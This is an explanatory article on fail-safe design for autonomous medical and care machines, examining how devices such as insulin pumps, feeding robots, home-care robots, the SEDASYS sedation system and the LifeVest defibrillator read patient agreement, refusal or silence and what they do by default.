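# Fail-safe design for AI systems that act on patients

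## Machines that act on patients, and what failing safely means

A growing number of medical and care machines act on a person's body or daily care without a clinician ordering each step. An insulin pump changes a dose, an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock, and a kitchen robot can phone for help. Fail-safe design means designing a machine so that a fault or a missing instruction leads to the least harmful state available. Engineers have long used it in railways, lifts and reactors, where that state is usually easy to identify. It is harder to apply to machines that act on patients, because stopping a treatment can injure them and because they have a say in what is done to them, even when the machine is working perfectly.

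### What the machines do, and how much they decide

Heather Agler is an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) describes an autonomous device as one that performs certain tasks or makes decisions "with limited or no human intervention". This definition covers a wide range of devices, from heart implants to software that reads scans. This section is about the ones that physically act on a patient.

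Closed-loop devices measure the patient and adjust the treatment themselves. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes three parts of such a device: a sensor that measures something in the body, an algorithm that calculates a correction, and an actuator that delivers or removes a drug, a gas, a fluid or energy. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats. Insulin systems adjust the dose to the patient's blood glucose, some anaesthesia machines adjust the drug to the brain's electrical activity, and some ventilators adjust oxygen to the level in the blood. People choose the treatment and its target, and the device makes each change in dose.

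Implanted cardiac devices detect an abnormal heart rhythm and correct it. They have to do this without human input, because a dangerous rhythm can make a patient faint before anyone can consult them.

Feeding and dressing arms work in contact with the body, bringing a spoon to the mouth or drawing a sleeve over an arm. They mostly decide which path to take, how fast to move and when to pull back. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) mention that feeding robots can give a person privacy at mealtimes, which a human carer cannot. They worry that a general belief that robots dehumanise care could keep feeding robots from being developed at all.

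Home-care robots fetch, remind, watch and call for help. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes systems that detect an unsafe attempt to leave the bed and ask whether the person wants help. Much of the work is still at the prototype stage. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, put an emergency function on a four-legged robot and tested it in 105 automated trials and 25 staged physical trials, with one researcher playing the patient. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, reports tests of a one-armed wheeled robot in a home-like setting. The robot chose its own routes around a moving person, and if it found no safe route, it paused and waited.

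Most surgical robots have little autonomy, although they look like the most autonomous of the machines that act on patients. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched FDA's databases up to December 2023 and graded the 49 robots they found on a five-level scale. Forty-two (86%) were at Level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously. Four could carry out a preprogrammed action for a particular task. Three reached Level 3, where the robot draws up a plan for the individual patient, and none went higher. One of those three mills bone for hip and knee implants while the surgeon watches. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on automation in the operating room, puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. The disagreement is more about grading than about what the machines do, since in both accounts a surgeon approves the plan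 and supervises the cutting.

Little had changed by September 2026. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) notes that on the da Vinci system, a widely known surgical robot, the surgeon still moves the camera and instruments from a console and remains responsible for the procedure. The most striking counter-example is from Johns Hopkins University, where in 2025 a robot completed a 17-step gallbladder removal on all eight gallbladders tested. The gallbladders were outside a living body, so the procedures involved no bleeding or anaesthesia. Agler shows a more typical use of machine learning in a cleared product, in which software moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the image.

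In 2026, the most autonomous machines tend to have the narrowest jobs. An insulin system acts all night without human approval, but it can only give more or less insulin. A home-care robot can take a far wider range of actions, with much less evidence to support its use.

### Failing safely when stopping is harmful

The railway brake is the standard example of fail-safe design. Air pressure holds the brakes off. If a pipe splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes go on, even if nobody notices the fault. Some railways apply the same idea to the driver, who must keep pressing a pedal at fixed intervals. If the driver collapses and stops pressing it, the train makes an emergency stop. A train can nearly always stop safely (a burning train in a tunnel is an exception), so its designers can make stopping the response to almost every problem.

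A ventilator has no such safe state. *Turn Your Alarms On!* (Lofsky, 2004) describes the case of a 32-year-old woman who was having her gallbladder removed under general anaesthesia. The anaesthesiologist stopped the ventilator while a technician took an x-ray for the surgeon. The film then stuck beneath the table, whose gears had jammed, and the anaesthesiologist went to help. The surgery resumed. Some time later he saw that her heart had slowed severely and realised that he had never restarted the ventilator. She died. Nothing in this account suggests that the ventilator was broken; it stayed off because he had stopped it and nobody restarted it.

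Her death shows why the definition of a safe state must cover the patient as well as the machine. A safe state is a condition of machine and patient together in which harm is acceptably unlikely for as long as that condition lasts. A stopped ventilator can meet this definition for the length of an x-ray but no longer meets it a few minutes later, even though the machine has not changed.

Other devices fall between the train and the ventilator. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a study in which a supervising computer monitored a patient's blood oxygen and stopped a pain-relief pump at signs of overdose. Stopping is the right response in that case, even though it leaves the patient in some pain. Closed-loop insulin systems return to a preset background rate if they fail, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate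 Inaccuracies*, a study of how to set that rate. A surgical robot that powers down during an operation can injure or kill the patient, as Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch point out. A home-care robot that stops its wheels is safe to stand next to, but stopping does not help someone lying on the floor in front of it.

Two more terms describe how a machine gets to a safe state. A fallback action is what the machine does when its normal way of deciding is unavailable or not trusted. FDA uses the narrower term "fallback mode" for the state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. A machine can also take a fallback action when every part works but it has no good basis for a decision. A default is the action designers choose in advance for when no instruction arrives, which in the x-ray case was to stay off. The two overlap when the machine normally decides by asking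 the patient, because an unanswered question then triggers both.

### Capacity, consent and deciding for someone else

An engineer can decide, without consulting the patient, what a ventilator should do when its power fails. Whether a robot should call an ambulance for someone who may not want one is a different kind of question, which medical ethics and law already have terms for discussing.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be able to decide whether he wants help getting up but unable to weigh the risks of a hip operation. A woman with diabetes may be too confused to decide anything while her blood sugar is low, but able to decide perfectly well half an hour later, after some juice. A machine therefore cannot look up capacity in a user profile. An entry from January recording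 that a user manages her own affairs is weak evidence of her capacity in March, when she has just hit her head.

Consent is informed, voluntary agreement by a person with capacity. Assent is expressed agreement that may fall short of that, such as a nod from someone who has not followed the explanation. The difference is easy to lose in software. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a method for turning broad principles into rules a machine can follow. They first say that a care robot should normally ask for the user's consent before calling a human operator, but in their worked example the principle of autonomy becomes a check named "humanAssents", which relies on voice recognition. A recognised "yes" establishes assent, but whether it is also consent depends on what the speaker understood,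 which speech recognition does not measure.

A surrogate is a person entitled to decide for a patient who lacks capacity. Surrogates follow one of two standards. Substituted judgment means deciding as the patient would have decided. Best interests means deciding what is best for the patient overall, taking into account their known wishes and values. Suppose a woman who has always said she would rather take her chances at home than go into hospital cracks her pelvis, and her daughter must decide for her. Under substituted judgment, the daughter may well keep her at home. Under best interests, the daughter gives her mother's wish real weight but also considers pain and the prospects of recovery, and may choose the hospital.

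An advance directive contains instructions that a person gives while they have capacity, for use if they lose it. It spares the surrogate some guesswork, provided the person foresaw the situation that arose.

### The person on the floor

A home-care robot enters a kitchen, and its camera shows a person lying on the floor. The robot can speak, listen, move closer, or call a relative or an ambulance. The person might not answer it.

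Meng and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures that about one in three people over 65 fall each year, and earlier research linking a long time on the floor to complications and death. A robot that calls for help too late can therefore leave someone to die. But they also cite findings that many older people who own an alarm pendant do not press it in a real emergency, because they do not want to burden others, and that false alarms make people trust a system less and attend less to the next alarm. People may stop using a robot that calls too readily.

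Designers have already given different answers. The quadruped that Meng and colleagues built asks "Are you okay?" and raises the alarm if nobody confirms in time. The robot in Calinescu and colleagues' example comes from the ALMI project, which worked with an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Its basic task was to detect a person on the floor and call emergency support, and the check for assent came from ethical frameworks for AI. The resulting sample rule withholds the call from anyone who does not assent, which, read literally, includes someone who is unconscious.

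Four different things can go wrong in that kitchen, and each calls for its own safeguard.

The machine may be faulty. FDA's list of device-related hazards for closed-loop devices includes noise in the measured signal, components that no longer meet their specification, and lost communication between parts. In the kitchen, the microphone might have failed, so the software receives nothing when the person says "I'm fine, I dropped an earring." Or the network might be down, so the robot's call never leaves the house. A fault is most dangerous while it is undetected, because nothing triggers the switch to the device's fallback mode.

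A machine can be uncertain even when all its parts work. A person lying down with closed eyes may have collapsed or may be asleep, so this combination makes Meng and colleagues' robot ask its question but does not shorten the time it waits for an answer. Closed-loop devices face the same problem because patients respond differently to a drug, and the same patient's response changes after a meal or a change of position. The machine needs more evidence, or a way of acting sensibly without it, because replacing a part does not reduce this kind of uncertainty.

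The patient may be unable to say what they want. A stroke can take away speech, and a blow to the head can leave someone able to talk but unable to follow a question. Better sensors can only partly solve this problem. Even if they establish beyond doubt that the person is unconscious, there is no instruction to detect, so the robot needs a default or someone else to ask.

Finally, the patient's instruction may be one that would harm them. For example, the person on the floor has a broken hip but clearly says, "Don't call anyone," and the robot recognizes the words correctly and with high confidence. If the person has capacity, this is a refusal, and a bad outcome alone may not justify overriding it. If the fall has taken away that capacity, the words carry less authority, but they are still evidence of what the person wants. The engineering guidance is of little use here. The patient-related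 hazards FDA describes are physiological, such as a variable drug response or a second therapy that interferes with the first, and do not include a patient who disagrees with the treatment.

A robot can have difficulty telling these situations apart. Silence may mean a dead microphone, a nap, a stroke, or a person who heard the question and would rather not reply. The person may even have answered. The speech software on Meng and colleagues' prototype recognizes only four commands and a handful of distress phrases, all in English, so the robot would treat a reply in Greek as silence. The situation can also change while the robot is responding. A person who firmly says "leave me alone" may be slurring two minutes later and silent after that.

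## Reading agreement, refusal and inability to answer

A machine needs an answer from a patient before it can follow the patient's wishes, so its designers have to decide which signals count as yes, which count as no, and how the machine should interpret the absence of a signal. Each way of answering tends to produce different mistakes, and a patient may lose the ability to answer in one way but still be able to answer in another.

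### How machines get an answer

One of the simplest channels is a button that the patient has to keep pressing. In *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), six people controlled a feeding robot this way. The robot brought food to about 15 inches from the mouth and waited. Holding the button moved the spoon forward, and letting go stopped it. Holding the button signals agreement, but letting go has the same effect whether the person has changed her mind or fainted, so the robot responds to refusal and inability to answer in the same way. The signal can be wrong if a spasm clenches the patient's hand on the button when she doesn't agree, or if her tired hand slips off when she does.

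Many people who need feeding cannot hold a button, so some robots wait for an open mouth instead. A closed mouth then counts as no or not yet, and the robot cannot distinguish someone who is full from someone who is still chewing. Talking and yawning can look like a request for food. Padmanabha and colleagues point out that signalling for every bite can be distracting and intrusive, especially in company, and their system needs no deliberate signal. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat detect head movements, chewing and speech. Software uses these readings to predict ŷ, the number of seconds until the next bite. The robot advances if ŷ ≤ τ and stops if ŷ > τ, where τ is a threshold that the user sets. A higher threshold brings the food sooner, but also more often when the person does not want it. Most of the 15 people without impairments who tried the system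 preferred it to the alternatives, and two people with motor impairments tested it at home. Someone who has stopped chewing because she is full could still produce much the same readings as someone ready for more.

Patients also refuse by pushing the spoon out or turning away. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) stops automatically when the force on its utensil exceeds 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. A force sensor cannot distinguish a deliberate push from a cough or a fork that has hit a tooth, but stopping is the right response to all three. Missed refusals are more worrying. A person who turns her head before the fork arrives puts no force on it, and a very weak person may not manage 3 newtons. All 11 people in the test were able-bodied, so the results do not show whether the robot's intended users could push hard enough.

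*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) distinguishes cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for the moment, revoke it or attach a condition. A woman who tells a dressing robot "not yet" is withholding consent, and the robot should come back later. A program that recognises only yes and no will either dress her now or not at all. If someone lying on the kitchen floor says "call my sister, not an ambulance", that is a conditional yes, and a robot that detects only the word "ambulance" could call one.

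People also answer indirectly. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) give the example "that scared me, it's too fast!", which contains no instruction but should slow a robot down. They showed videos of a kitchen robot to ten adults with paralysis and used a language model to turn their free comments into rules for the robot's speed, distance and notifications. Commenting took about six minutes on average. When the participants chose between pairs of settings instead, they completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons in half an hour, and the effort exhausted them. A machine that asks too many questions can therefore wear out the patient. Collecting preferences beforehand reduces the number of questions, but a person who comments on a video has not consented to a particular touch later.

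Patients can answer by gaze, either by looking at an answer on a screen or by blinking in an agreed pattern. People also look at things without choosing them, so designers usually require a longer look than normal to register a choice. A missing answer may only mean that the patient's eyes are closed. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. When she joined the trial, she communicated with an eye-gaze device and blinks. At night, medical tape kept her eyes closed so that they would not dry out, and she could not answer by gaze.

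She also had electrodes on the surface of her brain, which let her click on a computer by trying to tap her fingers. When the researchers ran the daytime software on 86 hours of night recordings from before she used the system at night, it registered 245 unintended clicks an hour. They therefore designed a separate way for her to call at night. She had to attempt a hand movement during one breath of her ventilator, rest during the next, and repeat this about a dozen times, which took roughly a minute and a half. If the system didn't detect this pattern, it did nothing, whether she was asleep, content, or trying to call and failing.

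Unintended signals matter more when they move a limb. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* includes a small study of a brain-controlled assistive glove. For its two participants with ALS, 68% to 95% of the detected commands were intended.

### Kinds of consent

A patient's signal is only evidence of what the patient wants, even when the machine reads it correctly. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish the two using categories from the law of intentional torts, which covers wrongs such as touching people against their will.

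Actual consent is the person's own willingness. She may state it ("yes, left sleeve first") or show it by holding out her arm to the dressing robot.

Consent is apparent when the person is unwilling but the actor reasonably believes that she is willing. Sarathy and colleagues describe a nurse who, not knowing that a woman is averse to touch, takes her blood pressure on her first ever visit to a doctor. A feeding robot that mistakes a yawn for a request would be in a similar position. Apparent consent can excuse the actor, but it does not make the act right, and nobody can rely on it after learning of the objection. Arguably, a manufacturer that knows how often its robot mistakes yawns for requests could not rely on it either.

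Presumed consent applies when the actor knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked. A robot that calls an ambulance for an unconscious person acts on presumed consent. The law requires more of anyone who relies on it, such as proof that the contact was minor and customary.

Constructive consent overrides a person's actual objection on the grounds that a reasonable person would agree. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident although the driver demands to leave. In a hospital, a transport robot might block a corridor for a minute while a resuscitation team passes, even though a patient in a wheelchair protests. Constructive consent covers only minor acts with a good social justification, so it would not permit injecting a sedative into someone who has refused it.

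Sarathy and colleagues worry that presumed and constructive consent together begin to erode personal autonomy. They ask whether a robot should ever presume consent, or only for a few specifically designed behaviours, but they also do not want a robot to stand by in an emergency. Limiting presumed consent to a short list of behaviours seems the better compromise, because a patient can read the list in advance and strike out an entry, but cannot correct a machine's guess about her wishes while she is unconscious.

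They also discuss reluctant consent, giving the example of a taxi passenger who says nothing as the driver takes a route that brings back a past trauma. A patient may likewise let a robot wash her because she thinks the alternative is no wash at all. She signals yes, but her reluctance doesn't show unless the machine or a carer offers her another option.

### Why refusing should be easier than agreeing

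When a patient agrees, she permits the machine to do something to her body that would otherwise be wrong. Her permission is valid only if she has the capacity to decide, has enough information and chooses freely. A refusal has to meet fewer conditions because it only withdraws permission, which she can do at any time. Patients may also need to refuse when they are least able to do so clearly, for instance with a spoon in their mouth during assisted feeding.

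The harms from the two possible mistakes usually support this asymmetry for machines that touch the patient, but they can support the opposite one for machines that fetch help.

| Error | Feeding robot | Robot that asks the person on the floor, "Shall I call for help?" | Night call system tested by Leinders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false yes | Food reaches someone who is still chewing and may choke | An ambulance comes for someone who dropped an earring | A caregiver comes without a call (8% of nights) |
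| Stopping on a false no | The patient waits and the food gets cold | Nobody comes for someone with a broken hip | A real call goes unnoticed (15% of nights) |

How sure a machine should be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let A be the harm of acting on a false yes, S the harm of stopping on a false no, and p the probability that the patient really agrees. Acting has the lower expected harm only if (1 − p)A < pS, which means p > A/(A + S). If pushing a spoon at someone who is still chewing is nine times as bad as making her wait, the threshold is 9/10, and the robot should stop as soon as it estimates more than a 10% chance that she does not want the food. For the person with a broken hip, the ratio may be reversed, and a little over a 10% chance that she wants help would justify the call. A mumbled "no" should therefore stop a spoon, but it should not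 send the robot out of the kitchen, since asking again does almost no harm. The formula does not settle how to treat a clear refusal from a person with capacity, because it has no term for her right to be left alone.

A refusal should also take little effort. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a feeding robot whose stop button fills the whole screen, so the user does not have to aim. With the brain implant in the study by Leinders and colleagues, the patient could click by briefly attempting to tap her fingers, but calling a caregiver or escaping from a menu by day took more than 7.6 seconds of sustained effort. The designers had a reason to require sustained effort, as the night recordings contained 13 accidental escapes an hour against 245 accidental clicks. A 7.6-second delay does little harm when she wants to leave a menu, but it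 would be far too long if the same signal had to stop a robot arm near her face. A button that she holds down to signal agreement avoids this problem because she can refuse by letting go, but she has to keep up the effort for as long as she agrees.

Sensitive refusal channels also produce false alarms, and designers often reduce the sensitivity to avoid them. The 2019 feeding robot had software that could detect when something was going wrong and withdraw the arm. For a study with eight people with motor impairments, its builders made the software less sensitive to avoid false alarms. They could do this because an experimenter always stood ready to stop the robot, but a user at home may have nobody standing by. Padmanabha and colleagues chose a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to moving at the right time and stopping at the right time. That is reasonable for predicting when people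 want a bite, but would be a poor test of whether a robot respects refusals.

Patients may also weigh the errors differently from an outsider. A paralysed woman studied by Leinders and colleagues preferred having fewer false night calls to having fewer missed ones, though an observer might think a missed call much worse than an unnecessary visit from her caregiver. When the researchers made the night call easier by reducing the required repetitions from 11 to 10, two false calls followed the next night. They went back to 11 because of her preference.

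The argument for easy refusal also depends on stopping being safe. For a patient on a ventilator, an easily triggered refusal should bring a person to the bedside rather than switch off the machine.

### Patients who are aware but cannot move

Some patients cannot move enough to use a button, their voice or even their eyes. In cognitive motor dissociation, a patient with a brain injury does not visibly respond to commands at the bedside, but brain imaging or recordings show that the patient is following them.

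Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for this condition in 353 adults at six centres. Within a week of testing each patient on a standard bedside scale, staff asked the patient to perform a task such as imagining a game of tennis while a brain scanner or scalp electrodes (EEG) recorded brain activity. Of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on the scan or the EEG. But the same methods detected a response in only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. Since they missed most of the patients already known to have this ability, a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

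The 25% is not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general, because the centres did not recruit a random sample and many of the patients had survived long enough to reach a specialist unit. The proportion also ranged from 2% to 45% between sites. The largest study of command-following in *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* used near-infrared light, a cheaper way to track brain activity, and found covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients. None of these figures applies to someone who fell in a kitchen two minutes ago. Half of the patients in the study by Bodien and colleagues had been injured at least 7.9 months earlier.

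A camera can sometimes detect responses that people overlook. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, tracked the pores on comatose patients' faces to within about 0.2 millimetres while a recording asked them to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. The software detected a response to the eye command in 30 of 36 patients. Clinicians saw eye-opening in 25, on average 4.1 days later than the software detected a response. Only 423 of the 872 videos were good enough to analyse, which would be a problem for any machine that had to rely on a single attempt.

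Detecting a response is far from enough to establish a patient's answer. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* mentions a well-known case in which a patient in a scanner imagined tennis for yes and walking around his house for no, and answered five of six questions correctly. Random guessing would get at least five right about one time in nine.

du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, tried a similar method at the bedside with 42 patients. Fourteen had a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness (awake with no sign of awareness), 17 were minimally conscious, and 11 were locked in, meaning aware but almost completely paralysed. Thirty-one passed the first assessment and 28 went on to yes-or-no questions, which a familiar voice asked and they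 answered by imagining one of two movements. The software decoded 76 to 78% of the answers correctly for the unresponsive and minimally conscious groups, and more than 80% for the locked-in group. When the researchers applied it to periods in which the patients were not answering, it still scored between 54 and 65.5%, so part of the apparent success may be noise. They calculated the accuracy afterwards, from recordings of many questions, and they say that reliable communication from single answers still needs testing.

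At 77% accuracy, almost one answer in four is wrong. If errors were independent, asking the question three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to about 87%, and asking five times would raise it to about 92%. Five answers would take about a minute at the study's pace. In practice, repetition will help less than this, because a patient who is drifting off is likely to miss several questions in a row. The resulting accuracy may be good enough for choosing music, but not for consenting to surgery.

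Results can be much better when the user is known to be awake. The man with ALS in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* used implanted electrodes to communicate for more than 3,800 hours at home, and he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. He could also tell the researchers which sentences were wrong. An apparently unconscious patient cannot do that, so nobody can be sure whether an odd answer is a machine error or the patient's opinion.

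Failure to use such a system is just as hard to interpret. Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025), in *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, assessed two people with end-stage ALS whom doctors would normally assume to be aware but locked in. Neither could control an interface designed to let them answer by attending to a recorded "yes" or "no", and brain scans and sleep recordings suggested that both had lost awareness. But in earlier tests of the same kind of system, three people who were locked in after a brainstem injury also could not control it. Short tests are harder to interpret because guessing can produce higher scores. Gobert and colleagues calculate that it can plausibly reach 62.5% on 40 questions, 70% on 20 and 83% on 12.

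### An answer does not prove capacity

A patient who answers a question has heard it and can respond, but capacity also requires her to understand and weigh the particular choice. Someone with delirium, a sudden confusion that comes and goes, may reply sensibly at noon but not an hour later. A person with dementia may agree politely to a proposal she has not followed, and a sedated patient may say yes just to be left alone. The people most likely to need a brain-computer channel are also at risk of impaired capacity. Gobert and colleagues cite earlier findings that up to 80% of people with ALS have cognitive or behavioural impairments by the end stage of the disease.

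Sarathy and colleagues argue that a robot must take capacity into account and list the groups that the law treats as lacking it, including children, people with mental disorders and people who are intoxicated. These categories are too coarse for care because capacity depends on the decision and the moment.

Sedation is the easiest of these conditions for a machine to allow for, because an infusion pump records the dose. Cheng and colleagues paused sedatives 15 to 30 minutes before testing where this was safe, and graded continuous sedation as light or deep from the drug and its infusion rate. However, the same dose affects some patients more strongly than others. Delirium is harder to allow for, and the camera was not designed to detect it. Sixteen of the 37 comatose patients in the study had delirium at some point in hospital. The software distinguished eye movements made in response to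 "open your eyes" from responses to other commands with 81% accuracy, which is some evidence that the patient understood those three words.

du Bois and colleagues came closer to testing thought itself. They adapted their questions from a common screening test for cognitive impairment and covered the patient's own life, simple logic, numbers and letters, and the current situation. They also tested how well software could sort patients into the three diagnostic groups, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Averaged across the groups, its accuracy was 55%, rising to 62% when they combined separate predictions from the brain signals and the bedside scales. With so few patients, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 43% and 80%. Even a perfect score would only have matched the patients' diagnoses. Neither this study nor the camera study measured whether a patient could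 weigh a medical decision.

The home robot has cruder tools. In *Get the Ball Rolling*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built software that looks at a scene, judges whether someone needs help and then sends the robot over to ask. They also collected example scenes that separate conscious people from unconscious ones. A woman who is awake but concussed would count as conscious, and her "I'm fine" would count as an answer. The robot could repeat the question a few minutes later, and it might notice that her replies contradict each other or that her speech has slowed. Either would be a good reason to bring in a person who can assess her. Even if her answers stay clear and consistent, she may not realise that her hip is broken.

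## What the machine does when the patient does not answer

A machine that gets no reply from a patient still has to do something, even if it only carries on as before. Two devices that American regulators have ruled on use a responsiveness test, a prompt used only to check whether the patient can answer. SEDASYS, a sedation machine, treated silence as a sign of too much drug and limited further dose increases, whereas a wearable defibrillator treats it as a sign that the wearer has lost consciousness and delivers a shock.

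### SEDASYS

The SEDASYS machine gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing. According to *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, by Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues, professional bodies in the United States recommended that only people trained in general anaesthesia give the drug, but there were too few of them for routine endoscopy. The manufacturer, Ethicon Endo-Surgery, wanted the machine to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give it safely.

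The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the test. The machine played a request and vibrated a handset in the patient's hand, and the patient squeezed a switch in reply. The response time appeared on a screen beside the oxygen level, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. The test is useful only if patients stop answering before they get into trouble. *Automated responsiveness test (ART) predicts loss of consciousness and adverse physiologic responses* (Doufas, Bakhshandeh and colleagues, 2001), a study of 20 volunteers, concluded that a similar test gives this early warning.

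When the patient did not answer, the machine kept giving the drug but limited how the team could increase the infusion rate. Even when the patient answered promptly, the first maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the team had to wait three minutes between increases, which is also how long the machine took to deliver a loading dose. Pambianco and colleagues point out that the machine could never raise the dose itself.

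The machine took stronger action when it detected problems with breathing or oxygen.

| What SEDASYS detected | What it did with the propofol | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to the handset | Limited increases in the rate | The infusion continued |
| Oxygen down to 92%, or breathing slowing (yellow alarm) | Suspended the infusion | The machine restarted it at a lower rate once the problem cleared |
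| Dangerously low oxygen, or no breathing (red alarm) | Stopped the infusion | A clinician had to restart it |
| Low blood pressure or an abnormal heart rate (red alarm) | Nothing | A clinician decided what to do |

The inaction in the last row was deliberate. The FDA explains that low blood pressure is not closely tied to over-sedation. It may come from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting, in which case reducing the drug may be the wrong response. The machine therefore alerted the clinician already in the room. Requiring a clinician to restart the drug after a red alarm was also reasonable for a sedative. If everyone forgets, the patient wakes up uncomfortable, whereas the woman whose anaesthesiologist forgot to restart her ventilator died.

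Some patients could not use the handset, however alert they were, because of deafness, severe arthritis or an amputation. For them, a member of the team could assess responsiveness and respond to the machine's prompts. An early study found similar results with this method but used it for only 20 patients. A second weakness was a button that let staff give a small extra dose for a moment of pain. The machine enforced a 90-second gap between these doses but did not block them when the patient was unresponsive, or even when she had stopped breathing. In the main trial, staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol.

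That trial, in 2007, randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to SEDASYS or to usual care, in which a nurse gave midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid. During colonoscopy, oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of the SEDASYS group and 15% of the usual-care group. The main measure combined the depth and length of these drops. SEDASYS did clearly better on it for colonoscopy, but for upper endoscopy the difference could have been chance. No patient in the SEDASYS group died or needed hospital admission, but 12 (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, against five (1.0%) in the usual-care group. That difference could also have been chance, but it is not reassuring, because SEDASYS was meant to prevent over-sedation.

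The trial cannot show how much the handset contributed. The two groups received different drugs, and SEDASYS automatically raised the oxygen supply whenever the patient's oxygen level dropped, which could explain much of the benefit. Testing the handset would have required a third group with the same machine and no prompts.

FDA's advisers voted 8 to 2 for conditional approval in 2009, but the agency withheld approval because of the over-sedation. It approved the machine in 2013 after Ethicon added a training programme and accepted the condition that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available wherever it was used. Ethicon's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016 because of poor sales. The staffing condition may have contributed to those poor sales, since a clinic that must keep an anaesthesia professional nearby has less reason to buy a machine meant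 to reduce the need for one.

### The wearable defibrillator

ZOLL's LifeVest is a vest for people whose risk of cardiac arrest is temporary or still uncertain, for example after a heart attack. It monitors the heart for two abnormal rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia (VT), the lower chambers of the heart beat too fast, and the patient may stay awake or collapse. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), these chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds.

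When the vest detects either rhythm, it vibrates against the skin and then sounds a siren that grows louder. A voice tells the patient to press the response buttons to delay treatment. The electrodes release a gel that helps conduct the current, and the voice warns bystanders not to touch the patient. If nobody has pressed the buttons, the vest delivers a shock, and it can give up to five in one episode. Reek, Burri and colleagues explain in *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* that the patient must press both buttons, which are on opposite sides of a monitor worn at the waist, and keep holding them, because the sequence continues if she lets go. A patient who faints therefore releases the buttons and can be shocked. The feeding robot works the opposite way, because its spoon moves only while the user holds a button and stops if the user faints and lets go.

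The alarms last at least 30 seconds because the designers wanted to shock only VT that had lasted that long. Reek and colleagues put the median time from the start of the abnormal rhythm to the shock at about 45 seconds. *Therapy optimization in patients with heart failure* lists five cases in which the shock came after 46 to 69 seconds.

Only the patient may press the vest's buttons, because someone else's press is not useful evidence that the patient is awake. ZOLL's *Information for Family and Caregivers* tells relatives never to let anyone else press them, and ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management* (2016) gives ambulance crews the same instruction. If a husband holds the buttons to spare his unconscious wife a shock, the vest treats her as awake and withholds the shock, and her heart goes on fibrillating. SEDASYS, by contrast, could accept an answer from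 a clinician because the clinician was reporting on the patient's condition.

At least one death may have followed from breaking this rule. In *Aggregate National Experience with the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, Chung, Szymkiewicz and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 3,569 American wearers. One patient's first shock worked, but the dangerous rhythm returned minutes later, the patient's spouse prevented a second shock, and the patient died. The spouse could have prevented the shock by holding the buttons or by pulling out the battery. Reek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had reported a death from improper use in recent years. ZOLL (2026) claims that nobody in a recent study of its vest died of VT or VF while wearing it. Both statements are reassuring, but the second comes from the manufacturer, and a button press that nobody witnessed might never be reported.

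A patent, *Medical device configured to test for user responsiveness*, proposes requiring a code or a particular sequence of presses that a bystander would not know. This would stop some bystanders from answering for the patient, but more conscious patients would fail to answer, since a frightened patient might forget the code and receive a shock while awake. Buttons can also fail, which makes an alert patient appear unconscious to the device. The FDA has counted 3,534 problem reports since 2021 in which a key or button on a wearable defibrillator did not work, though these reports do not show how often a patient needed the button at that moment.

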